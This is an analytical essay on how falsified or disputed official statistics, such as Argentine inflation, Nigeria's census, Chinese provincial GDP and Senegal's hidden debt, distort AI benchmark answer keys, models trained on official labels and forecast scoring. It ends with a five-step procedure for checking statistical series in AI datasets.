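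Suppose a country's fertility rate is 4.8 in a survey and 4.5 in the World Bank's data. Both figures can be honest, because the survey asks a sample of women about their recent births, while the World Bank uses a statistical model to combine several sources. If the answer key has 4.8, a model that learned the World Bank's figure will answer 4.5. Claude Opus 5, which graded all the answers, including its own, was instructed to accept rounding, such as 89 per cent for 88.9, but it would mark 4.5 as wrong because a gap of 0.3 children is not rounding.

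Using one source for every country at least keeps the countries comparable, but the final score doesn't show which questions had two defensible answers. Each question in the 54-country set already comes with notes for the grader that list acceptable variants, and these notes could include a second source's estimate.

A falsified key does more damage because it favours models that have learned the official figures. Suppose a share $f$ of the answers in a key are false, and two models each know a share $a$ of the facts. The model that has learned the official figures throughout scores $a$. The model that has learned the independent figures wherever the official ones are false scores $a(1-f)$, which is lower by $af$. If 5 per cent of the key is false and the models know 26 per cent of the facts, the more accurate model loses 1.3 points. If they know 90 per cent, it loses 4.5 points. False keys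 therefore matter more as models improve, and by then a developer trying to raise the score has mostly the disputed questions left to work on.

### Nigeria's 2006 census

Nigeria's last completed census, in 2006, counted about 140 million people. A state's population helps determine how much federal revenue it receives and how many seats it has in the lower house of parliament, so every state gains from a higher count. The census counted about 9.4 million people in the northern state of Kano and about 9.1 million in Lagos, the commercial centre. The Lagos State government rejected the census figure for Lagos and published its own count of about 17.5 million.

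A benchmark might ask which Nigerian state has the most people. The federal census gives Kano, but Lagos State's own count puts Lagos first by a wide margin. Using the Lagos count as the answer key would not make the benchmark neutral, because Lagos had the same motive to count high as every other state.

The choice of count has less effect on the national total. Using the Lagos count instead of the federal one raises Nigeria's population by about 6 per cent, from 140 million to about 149 million. Later estimates that start from the census carry the difference forward. At a growth rate of 2.6 per cent a year, 140 million becomes 217 million after 17 years, and 149 million becomes about 230 million. GDP per head would be about 6 per cent lower with the larger population, even if the GDP figure were exactly right. A grader that allows only for rounding would mark one of the two totals wrong.

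NaijaFacts mostly avoids this dispute. Only three of its Nigerian questions draw on the 2006 census, and one of them asks how many population classifications the census used. The answer, eight, does not depend on how many people lived in Lagos. Models answered the three questions correctly 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for questions on the 2024 survey. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from this that old Nigerian statistics are no easier to recall than new ones. The evidence is weak, however, because 9.2 per cent is only 11 correct answers out of 120, from eight models answering the same three questions in five languages.

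A benchmark's answer key can be correct even when it uses a disputed figure, as long as the question names the figure's source. For example, a question about how many people the 2006 census counted in Lagos has one correct answer, whether or not the count was accurate. Most of the Nigerian questions in NaijaFacts name the survey or census. A good score on these questions shows that a model can reproduce the reported figures, but it isn't evidence that the model's picture of Nigeria is accurate.

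### Looking figures up

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that assistants should look statistics up in official tables when a user asks for them. This would address the main weakness they found, because a model with access to the table doesn't need to remember it. It would also make part of their benchmark trivial. An assistant connected to the World Bank and survey databases that supplied the answers for the 54 countries could be marked correct on nearly all the statistical questions, including any where the database is wrong.

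Language models can struggle to find the right number even in tables that haven't been falsified. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, had models write database queries to answer questions from more than 2,000 tables published by Statistics Netherlands. The tables use codes for columns and categories, which a separate file explains. When given the correct tables, no model got more than 16 per cent of its answers fully correct.

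That number understates how well the models did. In 17 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, the query fetched the right entries and returned the right values, but the layout differed from the expected one, usually in its columns. A person reading the output would have had the correct answer. An assistant that can run a query, inspect the result and try again would probably do better. Choosing the right tables is a separate problem. A search tool trained for this task included every table needed in its first five suggestions for 65 per cent of the English questions and 56 per cent of the Dutch ones.

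Anyone who ignores the definitions can also misread the tables. One Dutch table includes biomass in "green energy" and another excludes it. Municipalities merge, and the way the price index treats electricity changed in 2023. An assistant that compares figures across such a change can report a rise or fall that never happened, and a reader can easily mistake the error for manipulation by the statistics office.

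Searching the open web is less reliable than querying a database. Gao and colleagues found that web search raised the accuracy of a Gemini model by 13.6 points but lowered that of GPT models by 11.4 points. Many of their questions were about small places with little written about them, so search may work better for national statistics.

Looking up a figure does not correct it if the source is false, and can make the false figure more convincing. A user who doubted an assistant's figure for Argentine inflation in 2010 could follow the link to a government website and find the same number.

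The OECD noted in July 2026 that AI systems may drop a figure's reference period or revision footnote when they pass it on. It cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles thirty times each and never mentioned a retraction. Statistics offices replace and discontinue series much as journals retract articles, so an assistant may keep quoting a withdrawn series as if it were current.

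Eurostat expressed its reservation about the Greek deficit figures in a footnote. Someone who got the number from an AI assistant that left out the footnote would have seen an ordinary EU statistic. A database can reduce this risk by storing the warning in the same record as the number, so that any query for the figure returns both.

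## Models trained to predict official figures

Developers train some models specifically to predict official figures, whereas language models pick them up incidentally from web text. These models estimate a district's GDP from satellite images, for example, or next month's inflation from news and social media, with the official figure as the label. The usual test on held-out data can't reveal that a model has learned to reproduce false figures, because the test labels come from the same government.

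### What a model learns from a distorted label

Take one training example, such as a province's reported growth in a given year, and write its label as

$$r = t + d + e,$$

where $t$ is the truth, $d$ is the distortion that someone introduced and $e$ is an honest slip that averages zero whatever the model's inputs $x$ are. Most models of this kind learn by minimising the average squared difference between prediction and label. With enough examples and enough flexibility, such a model ends up predicting the average label among cases with the same inputs:

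$$f(x) = E[r \mid x] = E[t \mid x] + E[d \mid x].$$

A model trained to predict official figures averages out honest errors, since their mean is zero. It still learns the deliberate distortion in those figures, and more data only makes it learn that distortion more precisely.

How the distortion spreads depends on whether the inputs identify the governments that distort their figures. A country name or province code does so directly, and coordinates or the look of roofs and fields in a photograph can do it almost as well. If the inputs don't identify these governments, the model spreads the distortion over all of them. For example, if 40 per cent of governments add 0.7 points to their growth figures, the model will add 0.28 points to every country's growth, including the honest ones.

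Closeness to a threshold can also predict how a figure is distorted. Suppose officials in a Chinese city lowered half of all PM10 readings between 151 and 155 to 149 so that more days would count as blue-sky days. On a day when satellite haze and weather data indicate a reading of 153, a model trained on the city's reports would predict 151, the average of 153 and 149.

Developers normally guard against a model that has learned the wrong thing by testing it on examples they kept out of training. For any model $g$, the expected squared error on such a test is

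$$E\big[(r - g(x))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big] + E\big[(g(x) - E[r \mid x])^2\big].$$

The first term, which includes the random slips, is the same for every model. The second term is zero for the model that learned the distortion. For an ideal honest model, which predicts $E[t \mid x]$, it equals the average of $(E[d \mid x])^2$. The honest model therefore scores worse than the model that learned the distortion whenever the distortion is predictable, even with unlimited test data.

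### A growth rate overstated by 35 per cent

Suppose ten economies each grow by 2 per cent. Five governments report 2 per cent, and the other five report 2.7 per cent, overstating growth by 35 per cent, Martinez's average for autocracies. The table compares three models by their average error in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction for the honest five, % | Prediction for the other five, % | Error against official figures | Error against the truth |
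|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the reported figure | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Gives the true figure | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Misses the reported figure by 0.3 either way | 1.7 or 2.3 | 2.4 or 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

When three models are scored against official figures, the one that reproduces them exactly gets a perfect score. The model that predicts the true values comes last because it is 0.7 points off for each of the five countries that exaggerate. The third model, which imitates the official figures imprecisely, ranks second even though it is the least accurate of the three about the actual economy.

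Random error of the same size doesn't change which model scores best. If all ten statistics offices were honest but missed by 0.7 points, up or down with equal chance, the truthful model, which always answers 2.0, would have an average squared error of 0.49. A model that always answers 2.7 would match the reported figure half the time and miss it by 1.4 points the rest, for an average of 0.98. Both models would score worse than with clean labels.

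### Satellite maps of GDP

Governments rarely publish GDP for areas smaller than a province or county, so researchers train models to estimate it. *Local GDP Estimates Around the World* (Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang, 2025) uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model's labels came from the official regional accounts of 48 countries. Most of these countries are rich, but they include Belarus, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. The researchers held out China for testing.

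The model predicts what share of a country's GDP each grid square produces. In nine large countries, including China, Russia and India, it predicts the share of the province's GDP instead. Training on shares removes one kind of distortion, because a government that overstates every region's GDP by 20 per cent leaves the shares unchanged. But the map shows GDP in money, so the researchers multiply each share by the official total. If a province's true GDP is 500 billion and it reports 600 billion, a district that the model correctly assigns a tenth of the province's GDP appears on the map with 60 billion instead of 50 billion.

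Shares can also be wrong when regions exaggerate by different amounts. If two cities each produce 50 billion and one reports 75 billion, their reported shares become 40 and 60 per cent. Leaving China out of training kept the best-documented case of uneven exaggeration out of the labels.

*Local GDP Estimates Around the World* reports an $R^2$ of more than 0.92 for predicting the level of GDP and more than 0.62 for predicting its change from year to year, both in regions outside the model's training data. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The figure for levels is less impressive because population is one of the inputs and GDP is high where many people live. In a version trained only on developed countries, population was the most important input at every resolution.

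For China, Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang compared their predictions with the GDP reported by cities in seven provinces, which they label "actual values" in their charts. The cities' figures come from provincial yearbooks, and some of those for Henan and Hubei date from before the national statistics office took over the calculation of provincial GDP. Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, which admitted to false figures, are not among the seven. If one of the cities had overstated its GDP by a third, the chart would have shown a correct prediction as an error.

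A newer World Bank map, described in *Reproducibility package for Fine-Scale Spatial Disaggregation Of Statistical Data* (Lee, Blankespoor and Newhouse, 2026), uses a neural network to spread national and regional GDP over small hexagons for 2015 to 2024. The network's training data include reported GDP for 1,661 regions in 83 countries and figures taken directly from the statistics offices of China, Russia, Kazakhstan and others. The estimates agree with known aggregates, which suits users who want to divide up the official total. But if Rosstat's figure for a region is too high, the sum of the region's hexagons will be too high by the same amount.

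Models that predict poverty mostly have better labels, because they learn from household surveys, and the interviewers gain nothing by recording high answers. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) trained the model Tempov on three million pairs of satellite images, then on surveys and censuses that record what households own. Tempov explained 63 per cent of the variation in wealth between places across Africa.

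To handle poor labels, Tempov also predicts both a value and a range for each place, and training gives less weight to places where the range is wide. This suits survey data, whose errors are largely random. It would do little against falsification, because a province that adds two points to its figures every year produces predictable labels, and training would give them more weight than an honest province's erratic ones.

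### Why a trained model can't check its own labels

Night lights are useful for detecting falsified GDP figures because statistics offices don't control the satellites. A model trained to predict official GDP from satellite images lacks this independence because it learns how to convert images into GDP from the official figures. If those figures are false, the conversion it learns will be wrong too.

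Suppose an auditor trains a model on reported growth and then flags the places where the report exceeds the prediction. The gap is

$$r - f(x) = (t - E[t \mid x]) + (d - E[d \mid x]) + e.$$

If every place with the same inputs exaggerates by the same amount, the second bracket is zero. A province with true growth of 2 per cent that always reports 2.7 will get a prediction of 2.7 and pass the audit. The auditor would catch only departures from the usual exaggeration, such as a governor who adds three points instead of 0.7.

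Greater accuracy therefore makes such a model worse at detecting falsified figures. Martinez's simpler regression can reveal exaggeration because its slopes vary only with a country's political system and a few other traits. A developer can easily lose this advantage, as *ReGNL* (2022) illustrates. The paper presents a neural network that estimates GDP from night lights, latitude and longitude, and suggests that similar methods could help scrutinise autocracies' GDP figures. The coordinates improve the predictions, but if the network were trained on those countries' own figures, they would also let it learn each country's habitual exaggeration. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Local Economies Global Perspective*, the inputs to Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang's model include national GDP per head. This official statistic also lets the model partly tell countries apart.

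Testing a model on whole countries left out of its training data is better than testing it on random grid squares. With a random split, the model has trained on other squares from the same country, and what it learned about that government's exaggeration raises its test score. But testing on left-out countries still compares the model's predictions with the figures their governments reported.

Solving this problem requires outside evidence. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) compared its estimates with four other indicators of prosperity as well as with held-out GDP figures. If a map of present-day GDP agreed less well with such indicators in places with a strong incentive to misreport, that would be a warning sign that wouldn't show up in an ordinary test score.

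### Training only on trusted places

The obvious remedy is to train only on countries with reliable statistics and apply the model elsewhere. Martinez did something like this. In UChicago Harris' *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that he began with the relationship between lights and growth in democracies with reliable data. The labels are then clean, but the gap between a report and a prediction has a new component. If $f_T$ is the model trained on trusted places, then on average

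$$E[r \mid x] - f_T(x) = E[d \mid x] + \big(E[t \mid x] - f_T(x)\big).$$

The last bracketed term is the transfer error, the true difference between the place with doubtful figures and places with trusted figures and the same inputs. The data provide no way to separate this error from the distortion.

Suppose that in trusted countries GDP grows by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent growth in night-time lights. In a doubtful country lights grow by 10 per cent, so the model predicts GDP growth of 3 per cent. If the country's true ratio is 0.4, perhaps because it exports oil, its honest report of 4 per cent will look exaggerated by a third. If the true ratio is 0.222, GDP grew by about 2.2 per cent, and a report inflated by 35 per cent will match the prediction.

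Differences of this size are common. Fiaschi and colleagues fit a single conversion rule to Brazil, Italy and the United States, and warn against applying it mechanically to poorer, more agricultural or dimly lit places. Even their trusted figures need some care, because the measure for Italian towns is taxable income, which leaves out income people don't declare.

Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang retrained their model without any developing countries and then predicted GDP in those countries. At the coarsest resolution, squares of one degree (about 110 kilometres at the equator), $R^2$ for GDP levels ranged from 88 per cent in Thailand to 99 per cent in Albania. The restricted model also did slightly better than the original on their Chinese tests, but they considered the gain too small to justify switching. A developer may therefore lose little accuracy by dropping doubtful labels.

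Caution is needed because shares of GDP follow population closely, which makes them easier to transfer than growth rates, and because Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang scored the restricted model against what they call "the truth", which is again the official accounts. Their growth scores are also odd. For annual changes in Thailand, $R^2$ was 92 per cent when the country was left out of the training data and −231 per cent, far worse than guessing the average, when it was included. Vietnam shows the same reversal. Leaving a country out of training should not improve its score that much, so the two calculations probably differ in some way, and the 92 per cent is weak evidence that growth estimates transfer.

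Other evidence suggests that many national statistics are hard to predict from other countries' data. *TerraNova* (2026), a general model of environmental and social data, hid 30 per cent of countries and estimated their indicators from the remaining countries. The correlation between estimates and reported values, averaged over 31 indicators, was 0.17 with four reporting countries and only 0.51 with 128. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would have been the same if all the hidden countries had inflated their figures by a third.

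When Zheng and colleagues applied Tempov to African countries it had not trained on, the correlation between its predictions and surveyed wealth stayed above about 0.8 (r² above 0.65), but the absolute levels it predicted were unreliable. A model transferred to new countries can therefore be a fair guide to which villages are poorer but a bad guide to how poor they are.

A few trustworthy local labels can correct much of this distortion. In Malawi, after training on the 2008 census, Tempov did about as well with 144 locations from a 2016 household survey, a tenth of the total, as rival models did with all of them. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, estimate that a full Demographic and Health Survey costs 1.5 to 2 million dollars per country. A survey a tenth the size would cost more than a tenth as much, since planning and training don't shrink in proportion, but it would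 still be cheap compared with most uses of the resulting map. The local labels have to come from a survey or something similar, because adjusting a transferred model to match the official total would reintroduce the distortion.

Sometimes a developer can train the model on years with trusted data instead of places with trusted data. Greenstone and colleagues did this to correct Chinese PM10 reports from before monitoring was automated. The stations and sensors were the same, so the error from transferring the model was probably much smaller than for a model trained in Germany.

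### Forecasts settled by an official release

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the current month or quarter, made before the official figure comes out. Several regional Federal Reserve Banks publish nowcasts, and language models can now produce them too. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate sixteen US indicators every hour until each official release. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all now superseded. Over six months, GPT-5 was as accurate as Bloomberg's consensus of professional economists, although accuracy varied widely by indicator.

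A model that forecasts a figure before it is published cannot have memorised the answer, but tests on past figures have to control for memorisation. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) compared language-model forecasts of US GDP and inflation with and without a filter against memorisation. The unfiltered GDP forecasts had smaller errors in four of six set-ups, but never by a statistically significant margin.

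Zhao and colleagues also score agents on more than their distance from the official number. One score simulates betting. Each hour the agent bets a dollar, at prediction-market prices, on the range that contains its estimate, and it wins if the official figure falls in that range. Suppose an economy grew by 2 per cent and the government publishes 2.7. If the range containing 2.7 costs 50 cents a share, an agent that chose it doubles its money, while one that correctly estimated 2.0 loses its dollar.

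Their other score uses share prices, which sounds more independent. The surprise in a release is its distance from the consensus, and the researchers estimated from past data how far each kind of surprise moves stock futures in the minutes around the announcement. They convert an agent's estimate $\hat X$ into a predicted price move,

$$\hat r = \beta \, \frac{\hat X - X^c}{\sigma},$$

where $X^c$ is the consensus, $\sigma$ the usual size of a surprise and $\beta$ the market's usual response. They then compare this with the actual move. An agent that matches the consensus scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. But traders are reacting to the published number. If the consensus is 2.0 and the release 2.7, the market moves on a surprise of 0.7 points, and the agent that gave the true 2.0 scores zero. The method does have one safeguard. In a country whose investors ignored the official figures,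 $\beta$ would be close to zero and those figures would hardly count.

Agreement among forecasters also provides little evidence that an official figure is accurate. Four of the five central bank nowcasts in the study use essentially public government data, so they estimate one official figure from others. A price index that is too low could affect both the inputs and the result.

For many purposes, the official release is the right thing to predict. A holder of Argentina's inflation-linked bonds in 2010 needed to know what INDEC would publish, because the payout depended on it, and a forecast of true inflation would have lost them money. The same goes for anyone predicting benefit increases, market reactions or whether a government will announce that it has met its target. In the United States, where nobody has shown falsification, the official figure is also a reasonable proxy for actual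 economic conditions, apart from revisions. A forecaster who predicts the revised figure better than the initial one still loses under a rule that pays based on the initial figure.

When a country's official figures are in doubt, a model's accuracy in predicting them is not good evidence that it understands the economy. In Turkey, the official inflation rate and ENAG's were 14 percentage points apart in November 2026. A model that predicted the official 30 per cent would have done very well on a benchmark settled by the state statistics institute. This would show that the model understood the institute's behaviour, but not whether it knew how much prices had risen. A system that learns to predict official inflation from online text, as in *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025), could learn the institute's behaviour in this way without anyone noticing. If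 it were trained on Argentina's figures from the years when the government understated inflation, it would learn to predict 8 per cent when online text suggested that prices were rising by 20 per cent.

Falsified series can be easier to forecast than accurate ones. In the week when Russia reported between 790 and 799 COVID-19 deaths every day, a constant forecast of 795 would have missed by fewer than three deaths a day on average. If the counts had varied as much as expected by chance, the best possible forecast would have missed by about 22. A benchmark covering many countries could therefore give models their highest scores on the countries with the least reliable data.

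Developers have also begun to train on such questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides replayable environments for training and testing forecasting agents. When an official release settles a question, the official figure again becomes a label, and an agent that has learned how a government distorts its figures will earn more reward than one that has learned only how the economy is doing.

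## What the cases share and a checking procedure for AI datasets

The table below compares the main cases and adds a newer one from Senegal. The last column is a judgement of how good the evidence is, which is largely unrelated to the size of the distortion.

| Figure | Who gained | Test | Estimated distortion | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's consumer prices, from 2007 | A government hiding inflation | Online shop prices | About 12 points a year too low | Strong; the method worked in four other countries |
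| Greece's deficit for 2009 | A government facing EU limits | EU review, first digits | 3.7% of GDP forecast, 15.4% after correction | Strong for misreporting, though a recession explains part of the gap |
| Senegal's government debt, end of 2023 | A government that wanted cheap loans | Audits | 74.4% of GDP reported, 111.0% after audits | Strong |
| GDP growth in autocracies | Rulers claiming prosperity | Night lights | About 35% too high | Moderate on average, weak for any one country |
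| GDP of Chinese provinces | Officials seeking promotion | Adding up, tax records | 22% in Liaoning; perhaps a point a year nationally | Strong for Liaoning, moderate nationally |
| PM10 pollution in Chinese cities | Mayors graded on clean days | Bunching, automated monitors | About 35 µg/m³ too low | Strong |
| DTP3 vaccinations in Africa | Governments paid per child | Household surveys, measles counts | About 5% too high, on top of older errors | Moderate; unclear who knew |
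| School enrolment in Africa | Schools funded per pupil | Household surveys | Gap with surveys grew by about 10 points | Weak; registered pupils may not attend |
| Russia's COVID-19 deaths to April 2021 | Officials blamed for deaths | Excess deaths, low variation | Excess deaths 4.5 times the announced toll | Strong |
| Russia's wartime GDP | A government at war | Price estimates, night lights | From nothing to 23% too high | Disputed |

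Senegal's case resembles Greece's. Under President Macky Sall, who left office in 2024, the government reported its debt at the end of 2023 as 74.4 per cent of GDP. In February 2025 the country's Court of Auditors put it at 99.7 per cent. The IMF (2025) accepted the court's findings and noted that revision raised the average deficit for 2019 to 2023 by 5.6 percentage points of GDP. By August an international audit firm had found more debt, and the IMF (2025) put the new figure at 111.0 per cent.

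The head of the IMF's mission called the under-reporting "a very conscious decision" (allAfrica, *Senegal*). He said the low figure reassured investors, so the government could borrow more and pay less interest (Benin Web TV, *Senegal*).

### What a list of suspected cases can't measure

In every row, someone who could influence the number stood to gain from it, and where the evidence is strong, the error favored that person. The proof rarely came from statistics alone. In Greece, Liaoning and Senegal, new leaders exposed figures that their predecessors had published. New leaders have their own reason to make the old figures look bad, so the outside audits in Senegal matter.

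The table can't show how much official data governments falsify, because researchers examined these figures after something had already made them suspicious. Large distortions are also easier to detect than small ones, so the distortions in the table are probably larger than is typical, and the number of undiscovered cases is unknown.

Studies that tested every member of a group give a better idea, but their results vary widely. The low-variation test flagged the COVID-19 death counts of 17 of 237 countries and territories (7 per cent), and the bunching test flagged the PM10 data of 61 of 111 Chinese cities (55 per cent). Officials in both groups had an unusually strong reason to cheat, so neither share applies to a series that nobody's career depends on. The arithmetic below assumes, purely for convenience, that 5 per cent of a dataset's series are false.

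### Step 1: record the source, release date and method

Three different figures for Senegal's debt at the end of 2023 have appeared in under a year. If a dataset stores only the country, the year and a number, nobody can tell which figure it contains. Each record should also name the office that first produced the figure (rarely the World Bank), the release date and the method the office says it used.

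It should also state whether the number is a measurement or an estimate. The IMF's *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026) tells country teams to separate official statistics, other sources and their own estimates in every table. A dataset builder can do the same with one extra column.

Nigeria's poverty rate shows why the column is useful. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026), in *Data for Development*, compare two World Bank figures for 2022. The first, 34.8 per cent, was a 2018 survey rate projected forward using GDP growth. The second, 41.8 per cent, came from a 2022 survey. In a spreadsheet, both look like the same kind of number. If a government overstated its GDP growth, a projection like the first would understate poverty even if nobody had altered the poverty survey.

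### Step 2: list who gains from the number

For each series, the builder writes down who would benefit from a higher or lower figure and whether that person can influence it. Checking these incentives in the rules for aid, promotion or bond payments usually takes less time than running a statistical test.

The list also gives reason to dismiss many suspicious gaps as evidence of falsification. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights*, a 2013 review, reports that Burundi's official GDP shrank by 0.3 per cent a year while its night lights implied growth of 2.9 per cent. A gap of 3.2 points is large, but governments seldom gain by reporting a shrinking economy. Unless Burundi's government was understating growth to remain eligible for aid, a weak statistics office is the likelier explanation.

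### Step 3: run the cheap tests

Four tests need no outside data, but each works on a different kind of series. First-digit tests need hundreds of amounts that span several orders of magnitude. Adding-up tests need parts and a total, or monthly and yearly figures for the same thing. Tests for too little variation work on frequent counts, such as daily deaths, and bunching tests work where a published rule sets a threshold. Often none of them works on a single column of yearly growth rates, and the builder then has to go straight to step 4.

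Suppose a dataset has 1,000 series, of which 50 are false. A test that flags 60 per cent of the false series and 10 per cent of the genuine ones will flag 30 false series and 95 genuine ones, so only 24 per cent of its 125 flags are correct. It also misses 20 false series.

Using the list from step 2 improves these numbers without a better test. If 200 of the series have a producer with a strong incentive, and 40 of the 50 false series are among them, testing only those 200 gives 24 correct flags and 16 false alarms. That makes 60 per cent of the flags right, but it misses 6 false series that testing every series would have caught.

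A second test also helps if it is independent of the first, meaning that an honest series that failed the first test is no more likely than any other honest series to fail the second. With the same rates, the second test flags 18 of the 30 false series that failed the first and 9 or 10 of the 95 honest ones. About 27 series remain, and roughly two thirds of them are false.

In practice, tests tend to fail together. Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate of each test and $\rho$ the correlation between their flags among honest series. Both tests flag the same honest series with probability

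$$\alpha^2 + \rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

The same formula gives the share of false series that both tests catch if $\alpha$ is replaced by the catch rate of 0.6.

| Correlation between the two tests | False series flagged by both | Honest series flagged by both | Share of flags that are right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9.5 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 21 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 52 | 31 |
| 1 | 30 | 95 | 24 |

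A modest correlation of 0.25 between two tests more than triples false alarms. Correlation arises when one innocent peculiarity causes data to fail both tests. For example, a small country that rounds its accounts to the nearest million may fail on both first and second digits, and the second failure then adds almost no evidence of falsification. Tests that use different records, such as tax receipts and satellite images, are less likely to produce false alarms for the same reason.

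### Anomaly detection on European regions

General-purpose anomaly detectors from machine learning look for unusual combinations of values. Oancea (2026), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Detecting Structural Anomalies in European Regional Statistics*, ran five of them on 2022 data for 260 regions, using GDP per head, unemployment, the share of adults with higher education, and population density. At least three detectors flagged each of 11 regions, including Brussels, Berlin, Vienna and Prague.

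A flag from three of the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five use the same four columns. Oancea also set three of the methods to flag about 5 per cent of regions, which they would do even if every figure were accurate. Capital cities are outliers for any method of this kind because they are rich and crowded, while a falsified figure that keeps a region close to the average would be missed.

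Some of the 11 regions appear to contain incorrect data, although Oancea writes that none does. Western Slovakia is listed with 63.2 per cent unemployment, roughly ten times the Slovak national rate. This is probably the rate for a subgroup, such as people with little schooling, because Oancea's script keeps only the first value when a region has several. Extremadura, a thinly populated part of Spain, is listed as more densely populated than Berlin. The code beside its name, ES64, is that of Melilla, a small Spanish city on the African coast, so the name is wrong and the density is about right.

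The detectors therefore seem to have found mistakes made while assembling the dataset. That is a good reason to run them early, since errors in downloading and labelling are probably more common than falsification, and the builder can fix them without accusing anyone.

### Deciding which flags to review first

Reviewing all 125 flags by hand is slow, and some matter more than others. Spain's national statistics office has the same problem with survey forms. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, trained a model on the office's archive of raw answers and staff corrections. The model ranked new forms from a health survey by how likely they were to contain an error. The first half of the ranking contained about 75 per cent of the errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a random order.

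A dataset builder can't copy the model, because only the office has the raw forms and because the corrections concern honest mistakes by respondents. The office's scoring rule is easier to borrow. For numerical answers, it multiplies the chance of an error by the error's likely size and by the answer's weight in the final total. In a dataset, the weight can be the number of training examples or questions that use the series. A series with a 24 per cent chance of being false by 5 points, used in three questions, scores 0.24 × 5 × 3, or 3.6. One with a 65 per cent chance of being false by 1 point, used in two questions, scores 1.3, so the builder can check it later.

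Barabesi and colleagues explain why training a model on known cases works badly for detecting customs fraud, and their reasons also apply to falsified statistics. Known cases are very few. The remaining records may include undetected fraud, because inspectors check only a small minority of them. Court verdicts arrive so late that the model learns methods fraudsters have since abandoned.

### Step 4: compare with a source the producer does not control

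Outside sources provide most of the strong evidence in the table, but they still need to be tested on cases where the answer is known, as the online price index was in Chile and Colombia. Wang and colleagues tested their night-lights measure of GDP exaggeration in two places where investigators later found that a party chief had falsified statistics. The measure rose by 2.46 percentage points in Liaoning and by 1.15 in the city of Zhenjiang during the periods in question. These results are encouraging, but two cases of known falsification can't show how often the measure rises as much in places with honest figures.

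A newer approach checks whether a reported fact has the consequences it should have. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Insurers can therefore earn more by recording illnesses that patients don't have, but they attribute the differences in their patients' records to better care and more check-ups. The approach can help separate these explanations because a recorded illness raises a patient's risk of dying only if it is real.

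The method needs a clean dataset for comparison, here the patients whom the government insures directly. Let $\tau'$ be the effect of a diagnosis on the risk of death according to the clean data, averaged over the patients an insurer reports as having it. Let $\tau$ be the effect in the insurer's own records, and $\delta'$ the effect in the clean data averaged over patients without the diagnosis. The share of the insurer's reported diagnoses that are false is

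$$\frac{\tau' - \tau}{\delta'}.$$

Suppose an illness raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points for everyone who has it, so that $\tau'$ and $\delta'$ are both 10. If the patients the insurer reports as ill have a death rate only 7 points higher than that of similar patients without the diagnosis, then 30 per cent of the diagnoses are false. The 70 per cent who are ill have 10 points of extra risk and the other 30 per cent have none, so the average is 7.

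In simulations where the true rate was known, the estimates stayed close to it, even when loan applicants' circumstances had genuinely changed. On the Medicare records, the method found significant misreporting for two diagnoses that raise payments and none for two that don't. For one of the diagnoses that raise payments, two of five insurers had rates clearly above zero. A standard anomaly detector failed on both the simulated and the real data because plausible false entries are not outliers.

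The Medicare result assumes that an illness has the same effect in both datasets, which insurers would dispute. If insurers screen more people and find milder cases, those patients are ill but die less often, and the formula counts some of their diagnoses as false. The zero estimates for unpaid diagnoses are reassuring only if insurers screen for those illnesses just as eagerly, which is doubtful because they have less reason to.

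Among official statistics, the method suits administrative data with a record for each person. Researchers could apply the same calculation to a health ministry's vaccination register if they could link it to later illness, since vaccinated children should catch measles less often. The years before a payment scheme began might serve as the clean data. GDP and inflation have no such records, and most governments don't publish the health records that exist.

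### Step 5: grade the series, not the country

International ratings of national statistics are not a reliable shortcut for detecting falsified data. The World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators score 188 economies from 0 to 100. According to Our World in Data's *statistical performance indicator* (2026), the score relies on openly available data, some of which the bank's team collects from statistics offices' own websites. Countries score higher when they run surveys and publish the results.

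Such a score can't detect a government that publishes false numbers promptly and in the right format. The World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025), published nine months after the Court of Auditors' report, names Senegal as one of five countries that did much better than their income would predict. Users can also miss false numbers. Channel Africa reports that all nine respondents to a survey for a later IMF assessment called Senegal's statistical methods sound. They may well be right about the methods, since the problem was loans that were never reported to the statisticians.

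The IMF rates data from A (adequate) to D, based on whether they are good enough for its economists to do their work. According to the IMF's own guide, earlier ratings were too generous. Evaluators found that more than 85 per cent of country teams had rated the data adequate or broadly adequate, partly because the teams worried about their relations with the government.

The sector ratings are more useful than the overall one. The IMF's template sets the overall grade to the median by default, so a country with a D for government finance and a B for everything else gets a B overall. Teams may override this, but someone building a dataset of budget deficits needs to know about the D. The review that gave India's national accounts a C gave its consumer price index a B, according to Scroll.in's *India’s GDP, other national accounts data given ‘C’ grade by IMF*. Grades also go out of date. After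 India replaced its GDP series, an IMF official said that the new method followed best practice, as The New Indian Express' *IMF backs India's updated GDP methodology, calls revision 'welcome development'* (2026) reported in October.

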